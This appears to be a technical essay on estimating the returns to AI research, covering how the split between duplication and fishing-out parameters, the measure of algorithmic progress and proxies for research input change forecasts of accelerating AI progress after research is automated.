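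### Why steady growth fixes only the ratio

Suppose that A starts at A₀ and grows at a constant rate g_A, while research input starts at I₀ and grows at a constant rate g_I. Putting both into the logarithm of the idea production function gives

ln g_A = (ln θ − β ln A₀ + λ ln I₀) + (λ g_I − β g_A) t

The left side doesn't change over time, so the term multiplied by t must be zero, which gives λ/β = g_A/g_I. The first bracket must equal ln g_A. These are two conditions on three unknowns, so one unknown remains free. For any positive λ, the record fits perfectly if

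β = λ g_I/g_A and θ = g_A A₀^β I₀^(−λ)

A longer record only repeats the same two conditions. The candidate values of λ differ only in what they imply about events that never happened. For example, if the number of researchers had doubled overnight, the pace of progress would have doubled with λ at 1 but risen by only 15% with λ at 0.2.

### How correlation shrinks the sample

Real series fluctuate around their trends, so the data usually contain some information about λ and β. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much. If ln A and ln I have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are worth about

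n(1 − ρ²)

uncorrelated observations for estimating the two parameters separately. The rule comes from linear regression, where the variance of each coefficient is inversely proportional to this quantity. A correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the sample, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves a fiftieth.

Their example is a dataset on the United States from 1948 to 2014, which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compiled for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). A is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Research input is spending on intellectual property divided by an estimate of researchers' wages. Because the correlation is 0.974, the 67 yearly values give only about as much information as three uncorrelated observations. Matching 67 uncorrelated observations would take about 1,300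 years of such data.

This problem affects the ratio of λ to β much less. The data show fairly precisely how far the effects of growing research input and harder-to-find ideas cancel, because that determines whether progress sped up or slowed down, but they show much less about how strong each effect is. In a regression with a correlation of 0.974, the standard error of the combined strength of the two effects is almost nine times that of the difference between them. The data therefore determine the ratio if both effects are clearly present and nearly cancel, but not if both could be close to zero.

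### The re-analysis of US productivity

Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to these data by maximum likelihood, with normally distributed noise. They could not use linear regression because US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the model to many artificially generated versions of the data.

| Parameter | Best estimate | Standard error |
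|---|---|---|
| Fishing-out parameter β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| Duplication parameter λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Returns to research r | 0.245 | unbounded |
| r, counting only refits with positive λ | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard error of r was 17.4 in a run of 100 refits, but that number has little meaning. The ratio r is λ/β, the estimates of λ and β are both roughly normally distributed, and the estimate of β can be close to zero. Dividing by a number near zero can give an arbitrarily large result, so the true standard error of r is infinite.

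Six of the 100 refits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without them, the standard error of r falls to 0.056. The estimate of r is therefore fairly precise if one already accepts that research input, as measured here, drives productivity.

Erdil and colleagues find little evidence that this measure of research affects productivity. A likelihood ratio test comparing the best fit with λ free to the best fit with λ set to zero gives a p-value of 0.13, so they cannot reject the hypothesis of no effect at the usual 0.05 level.

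Bloom and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing λ at 1. They get a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32, close to the 0.27 that comes from dividing the growth rates. Their β depends on that assumption, since the same r with a λ of 0.2 would imply a β of about 0.6.

There are two ways to read this result. On the first, research obviously contributes to productivity, and the test failed to detect it because the two series moved together too closely. In that case, the low r and the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find both stand. On the second, the number of researchers, measured this way, has little to do with productivity growth. Productivity would have grown at much the same rate without the increase in researchers, so their falling average output isn't evidence about how hard ideas are to find. Erdil and colleagues accept the first reading for anyone with independent reasons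 to believe that λ is well above zero, but stress that the data don't provide those reasons.

The test is weak evidence for the second reading. The estimate of λ plus or minus two standard errors runs from about −0.3 to 3, so the data are as compatible with a λ of 1 or 2 as with zero. It is also easier to find independent reasons for a positive λ in AI than in the whole economy. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. However, their argument concerns research in general and doesn't show that a particular count of researchers or papers measures research well.

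### How the split changes the speed of acceleration

After full automation on a fixed stock of computers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Li and colleagues write the exponent as

λ − β = β(r − 1)

so for any given r above 1, a larger β means faster acceleration. This may seem odd, since a large β means that ideas get harder to find quickly. But with r fixed, a larger β also implies a larger λ, and the growing AI workforce then has a stronger effect.

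The following comparison sets r at 1.4 and the length of the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| λ − β | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 87% | 57% |
| Doublings of A until progress is ten times faster | 16.6 | 4.2 |
| Total growth of A by then | 100,000-fold | 18-fold |
| Time until progress is ten times faster | 31 months | 9.5 months |

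The total growth of A may matter more than the time it takes. An 18-fold improvement in efficiency is modest by the standards of recent AI progress, but efficiency might reach physical limits before improving 100,000-fold. In that case, progress would never become ten times faster, even though r began above 1.

Tadepalli relates the speed-up to cumulative research instead of to A. Cumulative research here excludes duplicated work and includes research done before automation. Each 1% increase in it raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent, which is 0.4% when r is 1.4, whatever the value of β. This is consistent with the description in terms of A because A^β is proportional to cumulative research. Doubling A therefore means that cumulative research has quadrupled if β is 2, but has grown by 41% if β is 0.5.

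The 17-month forecast by Chan and colleagues uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from the central estimates of Ho and Whitfill for three fields of AI. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and becoming ten times faster requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up their lengths, each 76% of the one before:

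4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

With the same parameters, Li and colleagues calculate that the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, not the actual length of the first doubling, the answer is 16.65 months, because growth speeds up during that doubling. This ambiguity matters far less than the uncertainty about λ − β.

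The time until the equation reaches infinity is inversely proportional to λ − β, so this uncertainty allows for extremely long waits if λ − β is just above zero. Li and colleagues prove that if the probability density of λ − β doesn't vanish at zero, the expected wait is infinite even when λ is certain to exceed β. For example, suppose λ − β is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and the initial growth rate corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months. The median wait is then about 16 months, but there is a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years and a 0.7% chance of more than a century, and these long waits make the average infinite. A median or a range is therefore more informative than an average date.

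### How much of the split comes from the priors

The values 1.40 and 1.01 are based on a single average growth rate for each field, so most of the information about λ and β individually must come from the priors.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the half-Cauchy priors that Erdil and colleagues used in the same method. These priors don't change when a parameter is replaced by its reciprocal, so if the data fixed r exactly and contained no other information, the product of λ and β would have a median of 1. The median of λ would then be √r and the median of β would be 1/√r. The table compares these values with Erdil and colleagues' published estimates.

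| Field | Median r | λ from priors and r alone | Published λ | β from priors and r alone | Published β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.54 | 1.88 | 2.14 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.29 |

The published values are only 14% to 34% higher, and some of that gap may come from the priors on the other parameters. The averages that Chan and colleagues use fit the same pattern. Their ratio is 1.39, and at that ratio the priors alone would give a λ of 1.18 and a β of 0.85.

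The forecast of 17 months therefore depends heavily on the convention of centring the priors for λ and β on 1. Centring them on 0.3 would have given the same r, but with a λ of roughly 0.42 and a β of roughly 0.30. Progress would then take more than four years to become ten times faster. A forecast based on λ − β is therefore unreliable even if, as Ho and Whitfill hope, r is reliable.

### Episodes and panels

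A sudden change in research input can separate λ from β, because A takes time to change. If the number of researchers doubles in a month, the immediate change in the pace of progress depends only on λ. The gradual slowdown that follows, as A rises and ideas get harder to find, depends on β.

A halt in the growth of research input also helps separate λ from β. Suppose r is 1 and both efficiency (A) and research input have tripled every year. If research input then stays constant for two years, efficiency will end that period growing 1.4-fold a year if λ and β are both 1 (0.34 in natural logarithms), but 1.9-fold a year if both are 0.3 (0.66). Current measurements could easily miss this difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the logarithmic growth rate of language models' efficiency between 2012 and 2023 ran from 0.59 to 1.66 a year.

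Data from the chess engine Stockfish show that uneven growth makes it easier to estimate λ and β separately. Stockfish's testing and efficiency were much less correlated with each other than the corresponding US series were, and the standard errors of λ and β were 20% and 14% of the estimates, compared with 62% and 46% for the US data. AI has had no episode as useful, because although the hiring surge after ChatGPT's release changed the growth of research input, spending on computing power also surged, and the technology's success attracted the investment.

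Another option is to combine several fields in a panel and assume that they share the same λ and β. This works only if at least some of the fields depart from steady growth. Researchers can estimate only the ratio g_A/g_I from a field in steady growth, and adding more such fields only gives them more estimates of the same ratio. They also cannot simply compare levels across fields, because one field may progress faster if its research is generally more productive (a higher θ), and a unit of efficiency in chess has no natural equivalent in computer vision.

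The assumption that fields share parameters is also doubtful. The simple ratio of growth rates is about 1.5 for computer vision but 4.2 for solvers of logical formulas. Either the two fields have different returns or at least one was far from steady growth, and one average growth rate per field is not enough to tell which. A useful panel would need repeated measurements of A and research input in every field, including some fields where research effort stalled or shrank.

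### Estimates of λ from outside AI

Researchers could also take λ from other studies and combine it with an r estimated for AI. The difference between the parameters is then

λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

Economists have estimated λ for decades, mostly from patents and research spending. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists estimates from studies published between 1984 and 2006, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools many such studies and reports an average of around 0.2.

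These values imply much slower acceleration than the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. In the table, r stays at 1.4 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| λ | Source of the value | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest in the list by Besiroglu and colleagues | 17 years |
| 0.20 | Average found by Sequeira and Neves | 8.7 years |
| 0.85 | Highest in the list by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.2 years |
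| 1 | No duplication | 1.9 years |
| 1.40 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.4 years |

Ho and Whitfill consider values of λ above 1 unrealistic. Ruling them out would delay the tenfold speed-up by only about half a year. A λ as low as 0.2 would change the forecast completely. It would also require 58 doublings of efficiency, and progress would probably reach its limits before that many.

The average of 0.2 is not a reliable figure for AI. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not be representative. Estimates also tend to be higher when studies measure research by labour, as most estimates for AI do, and when they use instrumental variables. Random errors in measured research input bias estimates of λ downward. These considerations suggest a value above 0.2 but don't show how far above, and parameters from the wider economy may not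 apply to AI at all.

Even a perfect estimate of λ for human researchers might not apply to AI systems. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that automated researchers can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training, so they may be easier to coordinate. But copies of one model also share its biases, so they may be more likely to pursue the same ideas. The first difference would raise λ and the second would lower it.

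If λ changes with automation, whether progress accelerates can depend on how the historical r splits between λ and β. Suppose the historical r is 1.4 and AI researchers have a λ of 0.5. If human researchers had a λ of 1, then β is 0.71 and r after automation is 0.7, so progress slows. If human researchers had a λ of 0.35, then β is 0.25 and r after automation is 2, so progress accelerates. The historical data may fit both cases equally well.

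Trammell also doubts that any constant λ can describe a very large workforce. A constant λ implies that enough researchers could produce any given advance within minutes. In practice, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers need to divide up their work and combine what they find. Trammell therefore proposes that existing technology sets a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition for acceleration still holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint,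 so historical data provide little evidence about this ceiling.

Trammell suggests measuring duplication directly by giving different-sized teams of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed period. The teams would all start at the same level of efficiency, so early differences in their pace would reflect team size rather than how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

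## How the measure of progress changes the answer

Any study of duplication among AI teams needs a measure of what the teams achieve, and so does every estimate of r. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it, and different methods give different growth rates. The estimate of r changes in proportion to the growth rate.

### Holding a score fixed

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes the simpler method as drawing lines on a graph. A researcher picks a level of performance, lists the models that reached it, and keeps each model that needed less training compute than all earlier ones on the list. The researcher then plots the logarithm of that compute against the release date. The steepness of the downward line is g_A. For example, if a model needed a tenth of the training compute that another needed two years earlier, g_A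 is ln 10 divided by 2, or 1.15 a year.

Few models perform equally well, so each line is usually fitted to only a handful of points. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that efficiency grows fivefold a month, or 244 million-fold a year.

Estimates based on more models are less absurd but still high. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits such lines to models from 2023 to 2025 and finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is the rate for developers catching up to a level that someone has already reached. They can copy known methods and train on the outputs of leading models, so their gains may be larger than those that new research brings to the leaders.

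### Splitting performance into compute and a residual

The other method estimates how much of the performance improvement came from extra computing power and attributes the rest to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

They began by putting models on a common scale, because most tests become too easy within a few years. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted the formula

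score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%.

Next they estimated how much capability rises with training compute when algorithms stay the same. They used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes that share one training recipe. Within a generation, they assumed that

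C = s ln F + b

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The average slope s was 0.168.

They used this slope to calculate b for other models. Among models that were the most capable when released, b rose by 0.297 a year. They divided this rise by the slope to convert it into a saving in computing power, which gives a g_A of 1.77, or about sixfold a year.

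The result depends heavily on the slope, s. The slope was 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which imply gains of about fourfold and 20-fold a year. A lower slope means computing power explains less of the improvement, so more is attributed to algorithms. If research input triples every year, r is 1.3 with the LLaMA 2 slope and 2.7 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. The result also depends on the choice of models. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

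Statistical models can also be biased by their assumptions about companies. The 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that software quality was the same at every company at any given date, although some companies have better algorithms and data than others. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the growth estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

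In image recognition, the choice of method can change the estimate of r substantially. OpenAI held performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at the level of a 2012 model and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers in 2022 and found a doubling every 9 months. Replacing 9 months with 16 multiplies r by 9/16, a reduction of 44%. This would lower the ratio of growth rates for computer vision in the work of Erdil and colleagues from 1.45 to 0.82. Part of the difference may reflect improvements that help only larger models, which a fixed 2012 standard would miss. But the 95% confidence interval around the 9-month figure runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two results may not conflict.

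### Why r depends on the units

Even with perfect data, r would depend on the scale on which a researcher expresses progress. Suppose one researcher measures progress by A and another by B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. Both agree on which systems are better and on when each improvement happened. The growth rate of B is k times that of A, so

(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθ A^(−β) I^λ = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

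This is the idea production function again, with the same λ but with β/k in place of β. The returns measured with B are therefore

λ/(β/k) = k × λ/β = kr

Replacing the measure of progress A with A^k multiplies r by k. If k is 2, for example, an r of 0.8 becomes 1.6, even though the history of the technology is the same.

So a value of 1 has no special meaning until someone specifies how progress translates into research labour. Suppose that after full automation, research input is proportional to A^m. Putting I = cA^m into the idea production function makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(mλ−β), which rises with A only if

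r > 1/m

The threshold is 1 only if m is 1, that is, only if doubling A doubles research labour. Changing the units multiplies r and the threshold by the same factor, so it cannot change whether progress accelerates.

The capability scores of Ho, Denain and colleagues have no natural unit. Halving every C and D and doubling every a leaves all the predicted test scores unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by setting a to 1 for one test, WinoGrande. They found that METR's task time horizon, in minutes, is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58). The horizon therefore grows in proportion to training efficiency raised to the power of 3.69 × 0.168, or 0.62. Epoch AI publishes a stretched version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that capability on this index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in ln A.

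The table expresses the same yearly software progress, 0.297 units of C, in four ways. Research input triples every year.

| Measure of progress | Yearly growth from better software | r | Threshold if research labour is proportional to training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^C, on the original scale | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Task time horizon | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Training efficiency | 1.77 | 1.61 | 1 |
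| Exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 11.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

Each value of r is about 1.6 times its threshold. Comparing all four with 1 instead would suggest a rapid fizzle, steady growth or a very large explosion, depending on the row.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking how much one index point raises research productivity. They take r to be 1 for training efficiency, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider even 9% very likely an overestimate and conclude that AI has not reached the 15% threshold.

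But the 15% threshold depends on their choice of r. With an r of 1.61 it would be 9.6%, and with an r of 2.1 it would be 7.3%, below the 9% they calculated. The conclusion would then depend on the engineers having overstated their gains.

### What the published rates cover

Four rates of progress appear often in recent discussions of r. With research input tripling every year, these rates imply values of r from 1 to 2.1.

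The lowest rate, threefold a year, is rounded up from the result of a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The study covers only pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text. Its more exact halving time of 8.4 months gives an r of 0.90.

The 3.5-fold figure comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, found that the time horizon rises roughly as a power of training compute, and used this relationship to estimate the contribution of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list the result as covering the entire development process. Epoch AI classifies it as mostly pretraining, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant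 or a reasoning model.

Chan and colleagues take their doubling time of 4.5 months from Ho, Denain and colleagues. It reflects mostly pretraining, with some gains from post-training.

The highest of the four, tenfold a year, is Anson Ho's best guess, published through Epoch AI in February 2026. It is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to 50-fold, which would put r between 0.6 and 3.6, and Ho warns that the guess might be different on another day.

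| Rate of progress | Coverage | r if research input triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold a year | Mostly pretraining | 1.14 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | Mostly pretraining, most capable models | 1.68 |
| 10-fold a year | All training, best guess | 2.10 |
| 16-fold to 60-fold a year | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

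The last row uses the range from MIRI.

The rates also cover different years. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so the tenfold figure may not apply to earlier years.

Agreement between sources can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets out three published figures that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is a measurement of training efficiency, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices of running models, so they are not independent confirmations of one number.

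### Training, running and task length

Inference efficiency, or how efficiently an existing model runs, has the clearest link to research labour because it determines how many AI researchers the same computers can run. For this measure, m is 1. Better training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model with the same computers. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

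Suppose doubling training efficiency improved AI researchers enough to have the same effect as doubling their number twice. The relevant r would then be twice the r measured with training efficiency. If the improvement were equivalent to only half a doubling of their number, the relevant r would be half the measured r.

Inference prices reflect much more than algorithmic efficiency. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing account for part of this. Companies can also spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Companies with a fixed stock of computers could not keep cutting inference compute this way.

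*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, is the main study behind Tadepalli's r of 1.07. It found that inference efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. This figure has half the weight in Tadepalli's average, and three estimates of training efficiency have a sixth each. Used alone, the inference figure would give an r of 1.36. The training estimates would each give 1.15 for language model pretraining, 1.07 for image recognition, and 0.10 for the one that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale.

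METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than a capability score. But an estimate of r based on it depends on the period studied and on whether the researcher counts all of the horizon's growth or only the 46% that Tadepalli, using results from Whitfill and colleagues, attributes to software.

| Period | Doubling time of the horizon | r from all growth | r from the software share |
|---|---|---|---|
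| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Since 2024 | About 3 months | 2.52 | 1.16 |

The first two doubling times come from METR's January 2026 update and the third from Chan and colleagues. Research input again triples every year, and the calculation assumes the software share was the same in all three periods. Even the last column cannot be compared with 1 unless doubling the horizon doubles research labour, and nobody has shown that it does.

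### Whether better data counts as progress

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, and therefore prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress". Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

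Removing the contribution of data can lower r considerably. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. If research input triples each year, r would be 0.43.

Better data should count as progress only if automated researchers could keep improving it on a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data may bring only a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help produce more of the data used in post-training. Improvements of this second kind belong in A. A researcher who includes them should also count the work that went into the data as research input.

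Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of capability, but does not by itself let a company reach a higher level with the same computers. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded models known to be distilled, although companies don't always disclose how they trained a model.

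### Separate returns to efficiency and capability

A single measure of progress treats better researchers and more researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. In October 2026 Tadepalli proposed a model with two outputs: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

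If efficiency improves but capability does not, AI does its tasks ever faster, but research still has to wait for the tasks that only humans can do. If capability improves but efficiency does not, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates in the long run only if the returns to both are above 1, and the smaller return determines how strongly it accelerates.

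The returns to efficiency are the familiar ratio of growth rates, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07. The returns to capability are

(rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) g_I)

where σ describes how easily more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. At zero, tasks cannot replace each other at all.

No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also requires an estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks. In METR's collection of timed tasks, the share of working hours in tasks above a given length is roughly proportional to that length raised to the power of −1.31. Each doubling of the horizon would therefore automate about 60% of the remaining human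 work.

Software alone lengthens the horizon by 0.46 × 1.93, or 0.89, a year, so the human-only share shrinks by 1.31 × 0.89, or about 1.16, a year. With σ at 0.61 and research input growing by 0.86 a year, this gives returns to capability of 3.45. Doubling cumulative research would cut the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5.

In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, so it looks like the tighter constraint. But the 95% interval for the returns to capability, 0.60 to 8.22, also includes values below 1. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the central estimate of the returns to about 1.4. No one has measured σ for AI researchers and human researchers.

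The model also counts an AI system that does a task better than any human as merely more efficient, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems with far better judgement about what to investigate could speed up research in ways that extra copies could not. Because the model assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, it cannot describe what happens after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a different condition for acceleration by treating training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate technologies that improve each other. In their model the effects of the feedback loops add together, so progress in inference could help start an acceleration even when the training loop is too weak on its own. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, fast progress in capability can never make up for slow progress in efficiency. Settling which model is closer to the truth would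 require evidence on how far plentiful AI labour can compensate for tasks that AI still does badly.

### Reporting an estimate

Because of these differences, researchers should publish g_A and g_I separately, along with the years each one covers, so that readers can replace either rate without reconstructing the whole estimate. They should state whether g_A concerns training or inference, which models and tests it uses, whether it includes post-training and better data, and how it treats distilled models. They should also keep estimates based on different measures separate, because an average of returns to training efficiency and returns to task length has no clear meaning.

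Each estimate also needs a threshold in its own units. The sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency gives an r of 1.61 if research input triples. A researcher could report that progress would accelerate if each doubling of training efficiency raised the effective AI workforce by more than 54%, instead of comparing r with 1. The threshold would be 100% for an r of 1 and 39% for an r of 2.1.

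## Counting research effort when ideas come from outside the field

Estimates of r also need a measure of research input. Only its growth rate matters, not its level. If a count always covers exactly a tenth of the people who contribute to a field, it grows as fast as true research input, and the missing nine-tenths affect only the constant θ. The estimate goes wrong when the proxy and the true input grow at different rates. In steady growth,

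estimated r = true r × (growth rate of true research input / growth rate of the proxy)

A proxy that grows too fast makes r too low, and one that grows too slowly makes r too high.

Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure matters most in new fields, where the narrow measure starts from a low base. Suppose ten people work on chess engines and another 990 work on other game-playing programs. If 90 newcomers join the chess projects, the narrow count grows tenfold and the broad count grows by 9%. If the efficiency of chess engines also grows tenfold, r is 1 with the narrow count and 27 with the broad one. The narrow count is right if the other programmers contribute nothing to chess, and the broad count if they contribute as much as the chess developers.

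Ideally, researchers would choose the measure of research effort that best explains the observed progress. But Erdil and colleagues find that often no available measure explains progress significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. Bloom and colleagues dropped several case studies from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* for lack of a suitable input series. One was the falling price of light. Research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they did not know how to build a series that covered all of that research.

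### What the common proxies leave out

Counts of papers or authors cover only published research. Many people at AI companies train models without publishing anything, and if companies publish a shrinking share of their work, the paper count grows more slowly than research effort and the estimate of r is too high. The number of papers can also grow at a different rate from the number of authors. Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's proxy as a count of authors, but Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, partly because productive researchers publish more. If the number of authors grows by 20% a year and the number of papers per author grows by 5% a year, the paper count grows by 26% a year, and the estimate of r is about a fifth lower than with the author count.

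AI systems complicate paper counts further. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that took a project from the first idea to a finished paper, which reviewers accepted for a machine learning workshop. If such papers become common, paper counts will include an unknown amount of AI labour.

Company headcount includes researchers who don't publish, but also staff who don't do research. If total staff triples every year while research staff grows 2.2-fold, an r of 1.0 based on total staff would be about 1.4 based on research staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for staff figures that separate researchers from engineers and junior from senior employees.

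Spending combines salaries, equipment and computing power in one figure, but part of its growth may come from price changes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. They know of no ready-made price index for AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

Suppose spending quadruples every year, with a third going to salaries and two-thirds to computing power, while wages rise by 10% a year and the price of computing power falls by 25% a year. The natural log of real research input then rises by 1.55 a year. Adjusting only for wages would give 1.29. If A triples every year, r is 0.71 with the full adjustment and 0.85 with the wage adjustment alone.

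Heavy spending can raise prices. If companies double salaries to compete for the same researchers, spending grows without any increase in research, and the estimate of r will be too low unless the price index includes those salaries. An index based on the wages of all university graduates would miss most of the increase.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest averaging the growth rates of human labour, the compute used for experiments and the compute used to run AI systems as researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. These weights are correct if companies divide their budgets to get the most research for their money. Otherwise, the weights reflect only what companies believe each input is worth.

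### Ideas from other fields

Even a complete record of research on language models would omit some of the work behind them. The Transformer uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Ho and Whitfill note that this feature drew heavily on computer vision research, which their count of language papers omits. Adding every vision paper would overstate the research effort, because many have nothing to do with language models.

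University research creates a similar gap in company data. Ho and Whitfill say that academic work often inspires OpenAI's research, but OpenAI's staff and spending figures do not count the academics.

Some contributions to AI come from outside machine learning. The standard methods for training neural networks build on decades of work in statistics and numerical mathematics. Compiler researchers write the software that translates a program into efficient instructions for a chip. Hardware designers can make new algorithms practical. For example, low-precision arithmetic saves time only on chips that support it. A count of AI researchers includes almost none of these people.

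The resulting error depends on how much outside research contributes and how fast it grows. Suppose the measured input grows by 1.1 a year, and so does A. Dividing the two gives an r of 1.0. Now suppose half of the effective input comes from outside the field and grows by only 0.2 a year. Total research input then grows by

0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.65

and r is 1.1/0.65, or 1.69. The table gives r for other assumptions.

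| Yearly growth of outside research | r if a quarter of the input comes from outside | r if half comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

These figures assume that the outside share stays constant, so that 1% more outside research always raises the total by half a percent, or by a quarter of a percent in the middle column. If the two contributions add up instead, the faster-growing one soon makes up most of the total. In that case, r would be 1.24 if they were equal at the start of a three-year record and 2.69 if they became equal only at the end.

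Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher than their estimates because the number of researchers and the supply of computing power probably grow more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Companies own a growing share of large AI chip clusters, and universities produce a shrinking share of notable models. But Ho and Whitfill also say that outside ideas may be much less useful to leading companies because it is unclear whether those ideas work at the scale of the largest models. In that case, the outside share and the correction are both small.

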